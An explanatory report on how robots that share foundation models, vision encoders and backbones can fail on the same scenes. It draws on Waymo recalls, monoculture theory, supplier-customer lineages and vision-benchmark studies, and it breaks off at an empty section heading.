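# Correlated errors in robots built on a few shared foundation models

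## What does it mean for different robots to make the same mistake?

Correlated errors are errors that occur together more often than they would if each machine failed independently. In Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was driving along a shared centre turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless car belonging to Waymo, a US robotaxi company, hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces both to the same fault. The software mispredicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed different ways.

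Waymo then recalled the software. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists 444 affected units and gives the share with the defect as 100%. Both cars ran their software as built, with no worn or loose parts, so any other car with the same release would have had the same flaw when it met the same truck. The shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo owned all the cars and had updated every one by 12 January 2024.

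The two Waymo cars that failed on the same scene for the same reason belonged to one company. Robots for factories, warehouses and homes carry many brand names, but many robot makers build on AI models trained by a few suppliers, including Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Robots with different brands, arms and cameras might therefore fail together in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one AI model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that even models that different developers trained separately may process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses. This warning concerns general-purpose AI and doesn't establish how often robots make the same mistakes. Identifying where a shared fault could occur in a robot requires knowing how its model turns an image into a movement.

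### From camera image to movement

A foundation model is a large model that a supplier trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many uses. In robotics, it is usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction, such as "open the bottle", and outputs robot movements. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A policy is any trained program that chooses a robot's next action from what the robot senses, so a VLA model is one kind of policy.

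*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a template that almost every current VLA model follows. A vision encoder converts each camera image into a few hundred tokens, each a list of numbers that describes a patch of the image. If the robot has several cameras, the encoder processes each view separately and the model joins the results into one sequence. *SACQ* (2026), a paper on compressing VLA models, explains that a small module called the projector then converts these numbers into the form that the next part of the model accepts.

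The next part is the backbone, a vision-language model that a developer has already trained on images and text from the web. It processes the image tokens together with the words of the instruction and produces a representation, a set of numbers that encodes the scene in light of the task. The backbone lets a robot handle requests that no robot demonstration covered. For example, RT-2, an early VLA model from Google, used knowledge from the web data to pick up the object "that could be used as a hammer". The backbone is also by far the largest part. Backbones in open models typically have 2 to 7 billion weights, but *ScaleVLA* (2026) attached robot controls to an existing vision-language model with 552 billion.

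The action head comes last. It takes the representation and the current position of the robot's joints and produces a chunk of actions, which is a short sequence of movements. Many current heads produce the chunk by refining noise. In training, engineers blend a demonstrated movement with random numbers, and the head learns which direction leads from the noise back to the movement. In use, the head starts from pure noise and follows the learned direction in a few steps. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

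The robot finishes each chunk of movement before it looks again, so one misread image can determine the whole chunk. Because the head starts from random noise, two identical robots may still move somewhat differently in front of an identical scene. Copies of a model therefore share their interpretation of the scene more fully than the movements that depend on it.

### What a robot maker changes

Robot makers usually fine-tune a supplier's model, which means training it further on data for a particular robot or task. Typically, people steer the robot through the job many times by remote control, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat their actions in the same circumstances. This is necessary because each robot has its own embodiment. *Physical AI* uses that word for the platform together with its hands, sensors, motors and control interfaces, so swapping a two-fingered gripper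 for a jointed hand creates a new embodiment even on the same arm. A model does not learn from web data how an unfamiliar arm behaves on contact.

Fine-tuning can change much or little of a model. A maker with plenty of data and computing power can adjust all the weights. Low-rank adaptation takes less computing power because it trains only a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. A maker can also freeze the backbone and train only the parts closest to the action output, which preserves what the backbone has already learned.

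Freezing a shared backbone also preserves its faults. Suppose a supplier's backbone represents a clean glass door almost exactly as it represents an open doorway. Two makers freeze that backbone and fine-tune the rest of the model on demonstrations from their own robots, a wheeled delivery cart and a humanoid. Neither set of demonstrations includes glass doors, so both products inherit the fault, and nothing either maker has done would reveal it. If the makers had instead retrained all the weights on different data, the two models would have diverged from their common starting point, but how far their errors would have diverged would have to be measured.

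A workable definition of "the same mistake" is that both robots fail on the same scene, even if their movements and the resulting damage differ. At the glass door, the cart would roll and the humanoid would walk. The consequences might also differ, because a small initial error can carry a robot into situations that its demonstrations never covered, where further errors accumulate. Anyone who wants to count shared failures has to choose the scenes and define failure beforehand.

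### Measuring correlation

Take two robots, A and B, and a large set of scenes. Write P(A) for the probability that A fails on a scene drawn at random, P(B) for the same probability for B, and P(A and B) for the probability that both fail on it. If the failures are independent, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The errors are positively correlated when the left side is larger than the right. The pairwise correlation coefficient puts the gap on a standard scale:

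ρ = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))].

The correlation between two robots' failures is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the robots fail on exactly the same scenes. It is negative when each robot tends to succeed where the other fails.

Suppose robots A and B each fail on 1 scene in 100. Over 100,000 scenes, each fails 1,000 times, and if their failures were independent, both would fail on about 10 of the same scenes. If a test instead finds 500 shared failures, the joint probability is 0.005, fifty times the 0.0001 expected under independence, and the correlation is ρ = (0.005 − 0.0001) / 0.0099, or about 0.49. B then fails on half of the scenes where A fails, rather than on one in a hundred.

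Both versions have 2,000 failures in total. Correlation has not made either robot worse, so accidents per robot per year show no difference. The two robots now fail in the same scenes more often, which cuts the number of scenes with at least one failure from 1,990 to 1,500. But if B is used to check A, half of A's errors now go unnoticed, up from 1%.

The coefficient can reach 1 only if both robots fail equally often. If B fails much more often than A, it stays well below 1 even when B fails every time A does. A high coefficient also doesn't identify the cause. Thick fog may cause any camera-based robot to fail, and two unrelated models will then show a positive correlation because some scenes are hard for both. Showing that a shared model is the cause requires evidence that related pairs fail together more often than unrelated pairs do on the same scenes. The Phoenix collisions illustrate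 the mechanism, but they don't provide a failure rate, which would require knowing how many Waymo cars met the towed pickup and passed it safely. Waymo judged the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles to be exceptionally low, but the second collision came within minutes of the first because the towed pickup was still on the road and both cars ran the same software.

### Repeated errors, simultaneous errors and outages

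The coefficient doesn't measure when the scenes occur, and timing matters a good deal for the harm. Sometimes a shared error recurs on the same kind of scene at scattered times. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one such fault. A car that had yielded to a school bus could set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out, because the software had determined that the car might be in the bus's way. These errors can add up to a large total, but because they are spread out over time, a company that notices the early ones has a chance to correct the software before the rest occur.

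A common trigger removes that chance. Another Waymo filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says that on faster roads the car might slow down, but not stop, for floodwater it had detected as possibly impassable. One storm can put flooded lanes in front of many cars in the same hour. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes a similar case, in which two Amazon delivery drones fell to the ground four minutes apart in December 2024, from heights of 217 and 183 feet. A software update had made their lidar, a laser distance sensor, easier for rain to confuse. The faulty readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software cut power to the propellers. Both drones had the same update and flew in the same rain, and their model lacked a backup sensor that its predecessor had carried. The Phoenix case falls somewhere between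 the school buses and the drones, because a single odd scene moved through the city and one car after another encountered it.

An outage can also hit a whole fleet, but unlike an error, it is obvious because the robots stop. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis of Apollo Go, the service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters (2026) cited a traffic police officer who put the number at 100 or more, and the police spoke of a "system failure". Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles running into stationary cars. The concern about shared robot models is mainly about errors, because when a model misjudges a scene, the robots act wrongly while appearing to work, and their operator gets no signal that anything has failed.

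### Monoculture

Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar models. Computer security specialists had already borrowed the term from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region planted with one crop. Researchers usually expect monoculture to improve decisions in normal times but risk a rare collapse when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it does not always improve decisions, even in normal times.

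Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the pool with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy above the human level at which each firm does best to choose the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires would be better in total if both firms had used their human evaluators. This can happen without any shock, because a shared ranking gives the second firm the runner-up from a list whose mistakes have already shaped the first hire, instead of a fresh assessment of everyone who is left.

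The loss may be small. It is about 4% in one example with three candidates, barely visible in another with three firms, and zero under one standard model of ranking. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved that, in a more general version of the model, firms that each pursue their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total if no candidate has negative value and the rankings tend to order any pair correctly. Raghavan has since partly defended monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work, because the number of jobs is fixed and the firm that comes second must still hire somebody.

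Neither the 2021 result nor this defence transfers directly to robots, because both depend on firms competing for the same people, and two robots in different kitchens are not competing for anything. A fixed number of jobs limits how many applicants can lose out, but there is no such limit on how many robots may misjudge a wet floor on the same afternoon. The older worry from farming, a rare collapse, is more relevant to robots. The incentive in the hiring model does have a close counterpart. A robot maker choosing a supplier can measure how often its own product fails and will sensibly pick the model with the lowest failure rate. That rate does not show whether the failures coincide with those of a competitor's robots, and the maker has little reason of its own to find out.

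## Who supplies robot models, and which robot makers use them?

Robot brands that share a supplier may not use the same model. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the US start-up Physical Intelligence have together named dozens of companies that work with them, but many of these companies use other products, such as the supplier's simulators or chips, instead of its models. A fault in a supplier's weights can affect only the robots that run those weights or a fine-tuned version of them.

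### Four degrees of dependence

| What the robot maker does | What its robots have in common with those of the supplier's other customers |
|---|---|
| Runs the supplier's weights unchanged | The whole model, with all its misreadings of a scene |
| Fine-tunes the supplier's weights | Whatever the fine-tuning leaves in place |
| Trains its own model with the supplier's simulator or artificial data | Possible gaps in the simulated world, but no weights |
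| Buys only the supplier's chips | Hardware and basic software, which can break down together, but no interpretation of the scene |

A simulator is software that imitates physics and cameras so developers can train a model before trying it on a robot. A robot maker can fit several rows, for instance by fine-tuning one company's model and running it on another's chips.

Announcements are often vague about how much a robot maker uses a supplier's technology. In a press release of 16 March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described companies including FANUC, which makes industrial arms, and Figure, which makes humanoids, as "building on NVIDIA technology", a phrase that fits every row of the table.

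### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, controls who may use its robot models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models that it announced on 30 July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA model that can control an entire humanoid. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA model that runs on the robot's own computer. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") plans tasks that last several minutes, sends each step to the VLA model and checks whether the step worked.

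Developers can use ER 2 through Google AI Studio, which is open to the public. Only early-access partners get the two models that move a robot, and everyone else can join a waitlist on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* page. Two makers with unrelated movement models could therefore still share ER 2 as their planner. According to Parada, On-Device 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. With so little data added, most of what such a robot can do probably comes from the supplier.

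Apptronik, a humanoid robot maker in Austin, Texas, has worked with Google DeepMind since December 2024, when it announced the partnership in RoboticsTomorrow's *Apptronik Partners with Google DeepMind Robotics*. Its Apollo 2 humanoid now runs Gemini Robotics 2.5, which DeepMind released to its robotics partners on 10 November 2026. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, the robots picked loose metal brackets from a bin and sorted them into containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

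Apptronik fine-tunes the model. Its chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had markedly improved performance, which fell only slightly on the real production line. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports his comments and adds that the companies did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. Without the number of trials, it is hard to judge how reliable the 96% figure is.

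Data also flows back to the supplier. Apollo 2 robots gather training data at Apptronik's own site, at Google DeepMind and at customers such as Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO. According to Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot*, Apptronik says this data trains and refines the Gemini Robotics models. If the data goes into the general model, data from one maker's robots will affect how other makers' robots behave.

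Agile Robots, a Munich company, agreed to a similar exchange in March 2026. It plans to combine Gemini Robotics models with its industrial robots, and data from the robots' work will help improve the system, subject to agreed data rules. Wessling and Demaitre (2026), in *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid*, cite the company's figure of more than 20,000 robotics solutions installed worldwide. Agile Robots installed those before it announced the partnership, so the figure doesn't show how many robots run a Gemini model.

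Boston Dynamics, the US maker of the Atlas humanoid, has a looser tie to the Gemini Robotics models. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced joint research that aims to integrate them with Atlas. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Atlas, spoke of establishing "new kinds of visual-language-action models". Atlas may therefore end up with a model quite different from Apptronik's.

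The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* quotes Parada describing the laboratory's goal as an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". So far the laboratory has few named partners, and only Apptronik's work has reached a customer's production line in a public test.

### NVIDIA

NVIDIA has products for every row of the table. Its Jetson computers run models inside robots. Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab are simulators, and Cosmos is a family of "world models", which generate artificial scenes for training. GR00T is NVIDIA's line of VLA models for humanoids.

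The March press release lists ten humanoid makers, including 1X, Agility, Boston Dynamics and Figure, as users of Cosmos and the Isaac simulators. It separately lists five companies that are adopting GR00T models: AGIBOT, Humanoid, LG Electronics, NEURA Robotics and Noble Machines. Only these five have a declared tie to NVIDIA's robot weights.

The largest count of robots in the release, more than 2 million, is the number of industrial robots that FANUC, ABB Robotics, Yaskawa and KUKA have installed between them. These companies are adding NVIDIA's simulation software to the tools engineers use to plan and test production lines, and Jetson modules to their robot controllers. The count is unrelated to GR00T, and treating it as the number of robots that share a model would greatly overstate the exposure to correlated errors.

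Anyone can download GR00T 1.7, and a developer guide from NVIDIA shows how a maker would adapt it. In the guide's example, engineers record 400 demonstrations of a simulated robot moving an apple onto a plate. They then retrain the vision part, the projector and the action head, and leave the language part frozen. If two makers followed these steps, their language parts would be identical and their vision parts would derive from the same original. Makers can also use GR00T without appearing on any list, because it is openly available, so the five makers NVIDIA names are a minimum.

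### Why a partner's logo does not prove shared weights

Agility, a US company, makes a humanoid called Digit for warehouses and factories. NVIDIA's developer guide lists Agility among the adopters of the "GR00T platform". The platform is a set of tools, so adopting it doesn't necessarily mean using the GR00T model. According to the guide, these companies are integrating components "such as Isaac Teleop, Sim, Lab, and ROS", none of which is a VLA model. Isaac Teleop records demonstrations that people give by remote control, and Isaac ROS is software for running finished policies on a robot.

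NVIDIA's customer story *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) describes how Agility uses Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab to train a model that coordinates Digit's whole body. Training with NVIDIA's simulator doesn't require any GR00T weights, so Agility's name on the list is no reason to expect Digit to share GR00T's errors, such as misreading a certain kind of shelf.

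Two suppliers, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, name Boston Dynamics in their announcements. NVIDIA listed it as a user of Cosmos and the simulators two months after Boston Dynamics announced its research with Google DeepMind. In June 2026 NVIDIA also expanded an alliance with Hyundai, the majority owner of Boston Dynamics. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas*, describes Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, as central to that alliance. Adding up the companies on the two suppliers' lists would count Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots twice, because both appear on each list. The evidence for Atlas is simulator use and a research project, neither of which shows that a working Atlas runs the same weights as another company's robot.

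### Suppliers that make models for other companies' robots

Physical Intelligence is the clearest example of many companies starting from one set of weights. In October 2026 it opened a trial version of an API, a service that other companies' software can call over the internet. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a customer uploads data from its robots and fine-tunes a model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The customer's robot then gets its actions from that model through a hosted gateway.

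The company names nearly twenty users, none of them among the humanoid makers on NVIDIA's lists. Actor operates a wheel loader in Utah that scoops material into a dump truck with nobody in the loader's cab. Almond builds a two-armed robot called Axol, which could smooth the rough edges of parts for its own assembly after four days of work with the API. Other users include CloudChef, Chef Robotics, Ultra, Weave and Formic. These robots vary widely, but companies that fine-tune at about the same time are likely to start with the same base model.

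Most of the applications Physical Intelligence shows ran in its cloud, and some users had network connection problems. An outage there could stop robots of many brands at once. Hosting also lets the supplier replace the base model quickly, which could spread either a repair or a new fault. The older models π0 and π0.5 are openly available, so their users may not be among the API's customers.

Skild AI, another US start-up, puts its model into industrial robots sold under other companies' brands. NVIDIA's press release describes partnerships with ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, through which Skild AI would embed "a shared intelligence layer" in widely used robots. It also describes a partnership with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Skild AI is itself an NVIDIA customer, using Cosmos to generate data and Isaac to test its policies. An ABB arm could therefore depend on Skild AI for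 its model weights and on NVIDIA for some of the data used to train them.

A robot's brand doesn't reliably show which AI model it runs. An ABB arm and a Universal Robots arm may both run Skild AI's software. Two ABB arms may also run unrelated models, because a company called WORKR is fitting its own AI platform to ABB robots too.

### Makers with their own models

Some of the best-known humanoid makers train their own models. Figure introduced its VLA model, Helix, in February 2025, and 1X introduced its own, Redwood, a few months later. Consistent with this, NVIDIA lists both companies as users of Cosmos and the simulators but not as adopters of GR00T. Tesla also trains its Optimus humanoid itself, and *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) mentions Tesla as a competitor of Physical Intelligence rather than a customer.

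A fault in another firm's robot weights should not directly affect makers that train their own models, although those models may still start from someone else's backbone. But each maker's robots all depend on that maker's models. If every Optimus runs the same release, Tesla's fleet is in the same position as Waymo's cars in Phoenix. A maker that sells many robots can therefore create a monoculture without an outside supplier.

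### Chinese suppliers

Chinese chatbot developers have begun to move into robot models. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were hiring researchers for "physical AI", meaning models that can perceive and act in the real world. InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, adds that Moonshot and its competitor Z.ai already have small teams working on it and that MiniMax has advertised similar jobs.

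These are still plans, since no other maker is yet known to use a robot model from any of the four companies. DeepSeek has done the most to arrange future customers. When Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, listed its shares in August, DeepSeek bought about 2% of them, worth roughly $21 million, and the two agreed to work together on models for humanoids. DeepSeek has since invested in Grid Robotics, a start-up that works on robot training and foundation models, and DeepSeek's founder has met the heads of other humanoid makers.

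The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) reported in November that robot makers in China are also training models, using real-world data and simulations. Marco Wang, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, told the Financial Times that robot makers usually adapt models to their own machines, whereas the model developers have an advantage in building models that work across many machines. If Wang is right, the newcomers could both increase the number of suppliers and replace several makers' separate models with a common one.

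Robot makers in different countries share some model families. AGIBOT, one of the five companies adopting GR00T, is Chinese. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October that GPT-6, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had helped achieve breakthroughs in robot task planning and navigation. Two robots with unrelated movement models could therefore both act on the same bad plan from GPT-6.

### How to measure concentration

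The natural unit is the model lineage, meaning a set of base weights together with every fine-tuned version of it. Suppose someone counted all deployed robots and found the share s of each lineage. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is, adds up the squares of the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

H is 1 when all robots belong to one lineage and 1/n when n lineages have equal shares. In a large population, H equals the chance that two robots picked at random share a lineage, which makes it a useful measure for shared errors.

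If ten brands each have a tenth of all robots, H counted by brand is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If six of those brands fine-tune one supplier's weights, two fine-tune another's, and the other two each train a model from scratch, H counted by lineage is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.42. A buyer still sees ten equal brands, but two robots picked at random have a 42% chance of sharing a lineage, compared with a 10% chance of sharing a brand.

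H can also be combined with the correlation coefficient ρ. If two robots' failures have an average correlation of ρ(same) within a lineage and ρ(different) between lineages, the average over all pairs is

H × ρ(same) + (1 − H) × ρ(different).

If ρ(same) is 0.5 and ρ(different) is 0.1, both invented values, the average correlation is 0.14 when all ten brands have separate models and about 0.27 in the example with shared suppliers. The risk depends on these two correlations as well as on concentration. If fine-tuning made related models err almost independently, ρ(same) would be close to ρ(different) and H would hardly affect the average.

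The result depends on how the analyst defines a lineage. If two suppliers build VLA models on the same backbone, the models count as one lineage when lineages are defined by backbone, but as two when they are defined by finished model. Planning models and movement models need separate indices, because a robot may get them from different companies. Weighting robots by hours of work would also make sense, since a machine that runs two shifts a day encounters far more scenes than one in a demonstration room.

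### How many robots are at work

The suppliers' announcements name companies but do not count robots by model, so we cannot work out lineage shares or the index from them. The totals that companies and officials give measure other things. The 2 million industrial robots are an installed base of four brands, and Agile Robots' 20,000 solutions include much besides humanoids. 凤凰网's *教完聊天教干活* (2026) cites official figures of more than 40,000 humanoids built in China in the first half of 2026, with over 100,000 possible for the full year. These production figures do not show which models the robots run or whether they do paid work.

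Physical Intelligence could count the robots that use its hosted models, and Google DeepMind presumably knows where its few partners run theirs. NVIDIA cannot count the robots that use GR00T, because it has no control over a copy once someone has downloaded it. For a full count, robot makers would have to report the base model, its version and the number of machines in use.

Commercial work has begun, but its scale is hard to determine. Agility has deployed Digit at GXO and at Schaeffler, a maker of machine parts. Physical Intelligence describes Actor's wheel loader as a real commercial deployment, although Bloomberg's sources, cited by Dina, said in October that Physical Intelligence itself had no revenue yet. Skild AI said in September that its sales were running at more than $100 million a year, which suggests substantial paid business but does not show how many robots run its model. The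 Mercedes-Benz trial was still a proof of concept in November, and the Boston Dynamics project began as joint research.

Of these cases, Digit has the clearest record of work for customers, and its documented tie to NVIDIA is a simulator. Most documented cases of several brands starting from one supplier's weights are trials or recent deployments. A fault in those weights would probably reach far fewer robots today than the partner lists suggest. But the number could grow quickly, because a new customer of Google DeepMind or Physical Intelligence can adapt a model to its own machine in hours or days.

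## Which components do differently branded robot models have in common?

Robot model suppliers build on components designed by other companies. Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google. The backbone of NVIDIA's latest GR00T model uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Two robots with models from different suppliers can therefore share a component that neither supplier designed.

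Developers of robot models choose from a short list of backbones. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot platform, lists PaliGemma, Prismatic, SmolVLM and two generations of Qwen-VL as common choices.

### Lineage of the main models

| Robot model | Backbone | Vision encoder | Does training on robot data change the encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic, with the language model Llama 2 | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Yes |
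| π0 and π0.5 | PaliGemma | SigLIP | Yes |
| GR00T N1 | Eagle-2 | SigLIP 2 | Yes |
| GR00T N1.7 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B, with Qwen3-VL architecture | SigLIP 2, which Alibaba trained further | Yes, in NVIDIA's example for robot makers |
| SmolVLA | SmolVLM | SigLIP | No |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | A Gemma model, version undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenVLA is an open research model that researchers often use for comparison in later experiments. Its developers trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations, according to *OpenVLA* (2024). It is the only model in the table known to have two different encoders. Each encoder turns the image into 256 patch vectors. The model joins the two sets patch by patch before passing them to Llama 2, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

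A robot model can quickly change backbones while keeping its product name, as GR00T did. In GR00T N1, the Eagle-2 backbone held 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion weights (*GR00T N1*, 2025). N1.6 still had an Eagle backbone, but N1.7 replaced it with Cosmos-Reason2-2B. NVIDIA (2026) calls the upgrade a "drop-in swap", in which a robot maker points its software to the new model and keeps its existing settings.

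Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), mentions "our on-device Gemma models" without giving a version. The name Gemma alone doesn't identify the robot's encoder, because Google used SigLIP in Gemma 3 and a different network in Gemma 3n, its version for phones.

SigLIP or its successor appears in every row with a known encoder. But SigLIP is a family of encoders of several sizes, so two rows with the same name don't necessarily have the same weights. The models still share an approach to training their vision encoders, and that alone could give them similar weaknesses.

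### How CLIP and SigLIP learn from captions

SigLIP is a variant of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Both learn by matching images to captions. A training batch contains N images, each with its own caption. An image encoder turns image i into a unit vector xᵢ, and a text encoder turns caption j into a unit vector yⱼ. Their similarity is sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · yⱼ, which is highest when the vectors point the same way.

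For image i, CLIP's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

ℓᵢ = −log [exp(t × sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t × sᵢⱼ)],

where t is a learned scale. The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the correct caption. Suppose a batch has two captions, and the scaled scores for one image are 5 for its own caption and 2 for the other. The fraction is then 0.95 and the loss about 0.05. The full loss adds the same term with images and captions exchanged, and averages over the batch.

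SigLIP, which Google introduced in 2023, instead treats every combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(zᵢⱼ × (t × sᵢⱼ + b)).

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 if caption j belongs to image i and −1 if it doesn't, b is a learned offset, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. Training is easier to spread over many chips because no score depends on the rest of the batch.

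In both methods, the encoder learns only what helps to match captions. If two photographs show a mug with its handle on opposite sides, and both are captioned "a mug on a table", an encoder that gives them the same vector does no worse on either loss. But a robot that has to grasp the handle needs to know which side it is on. The same problem affects exact counts, positions and viewing angles, which captions seldom mention. SigLIP 2 adds other training tasks, such as locating the object that a phrase describes, partly to make up for this.

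DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, learns without captions to produce consistent features for different crops of the same picture and to predict hidden patches. OpenVLA's developers added it to SigLIP because earlier work had found that it improved spatial reasoning.

### The CLIP-blind pairs experiment

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, tested whether CLIP's omissions cause errors in complete vision-language models. They searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP represented almost identically (similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 represented quite differently (similarity below 0.6). They called these CLIP-blind pairs. For 150 of them, they identified the difference by eye and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%.

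People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model in 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right. LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a CLIP encoder, got 24.7%, no better than guessing.

Another test measured how well encoders alone match pairs of images to short descriptions. It covered nine visual patterns with 15 pairs each. The original CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs and SigLIP matched 37.8%. SigLIP matched 10 of the 15 pairs for colour, but only 4 for orientation and 3 for the relative position of objects. A CLIP-type encoder with 5 billion weights, more than five times as many as SigLIP, matched 33.3% overall.

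Tong and colleagues then compared CLIP's score on each of the nine patterns with the scores of complete models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both have CLIP encoders. It was 0.31 for GPT-4V but 0.72 for Google's Gemini, whose encoder was not public, so part of the agreement may come from some patterns being hard for any model. Because each correlation compares scores for nine categories, it can show that models did poorly on the same kinds of question, but not that they failed on the same pictures.

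Changing the encoder gives better evidence of cause. When the researchers replaced three quarters of CLIP's features with DINOv2's in the older LLaVA model, its score on the pairs rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, though DINOv2 had an advantage because the researchers had used it to select the pairs. The model's score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8.

The encoder does not account for all of the errors. LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 were both tested with CLIP at the same image resolution, but LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. Better training of the other parts had recovered details that the older model missed. If an encoder gave exactly the same output for two scenes, the rest of the model could not tell them apart, but CLIP's outputs for a CLIP-blind pair are only nearly identical. The search for these pairs also compared one summary vector per image, whereas these models receive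 576 patch vectors. A shared encoder can therefore make two models likely, but not certain, to make the same mistake.

### What newer models still get wrong

The best general-purpose models have improved greatly since 2023. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly on every repeat. Visual perception tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

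When Kelly and colleagues allowed four tries, the same five models reached 100%. They could extract the necessary details from the images but did not do so every time. Two robots that share an encoder are less likely to make an intermittent error at the same moment than to both miss a detail that the encoder always misses.

Models still fail together on harder images. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, and excludes those that models found too easy. Eight models from five developers tried each question three times. All eight failed all three times on 461 questions (16.0%), and on 61.8% of the counting questions. If the models had failed independently at the rates in the published results, all eight would have failed on about 0.5% of the questions. The two sets of results used different versions of one model, but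 even if the earlier version had failed every question, the expected figure would be 1.5%.

Some of the shared errors were identical. In one picture, a cartoon fox faces forward but looks to the left, and four models from different developers all answered, three times each, that it was looking at the viewer. The same four read the misspelled word "cirto" as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all 12 tries. For a panda hidden in a striped pattern, their answers varied between cat, tiger and fox. All three cases count as shared errors if that means failing on the same scene, but only the first two would lead robots to act on the same wrong answer.

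These models don't all share an encoder, so the results can't show that a shared encoder caused the overlap. They do show that choosing a different developer's model doesn't guarantee different errors. One of the eight, a Qwen3-VL model more than 100 times as large as GR00T N1.7's backbone, correctly answered 8.4% of the counting questions and 18.5% of those about relative orientation. The smaller backbone may do better or worse on the scenes a robot encounters, but its model family still has the weaknesses that researchers found in CLIP.

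However, spatial judgement is no longer a general weakness of the strongest models. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of questions about real scenes. On questions such as which object is closer, it scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. People still did better than all the standard models on simulated scenes.

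### Does retraining remove the common weakness?

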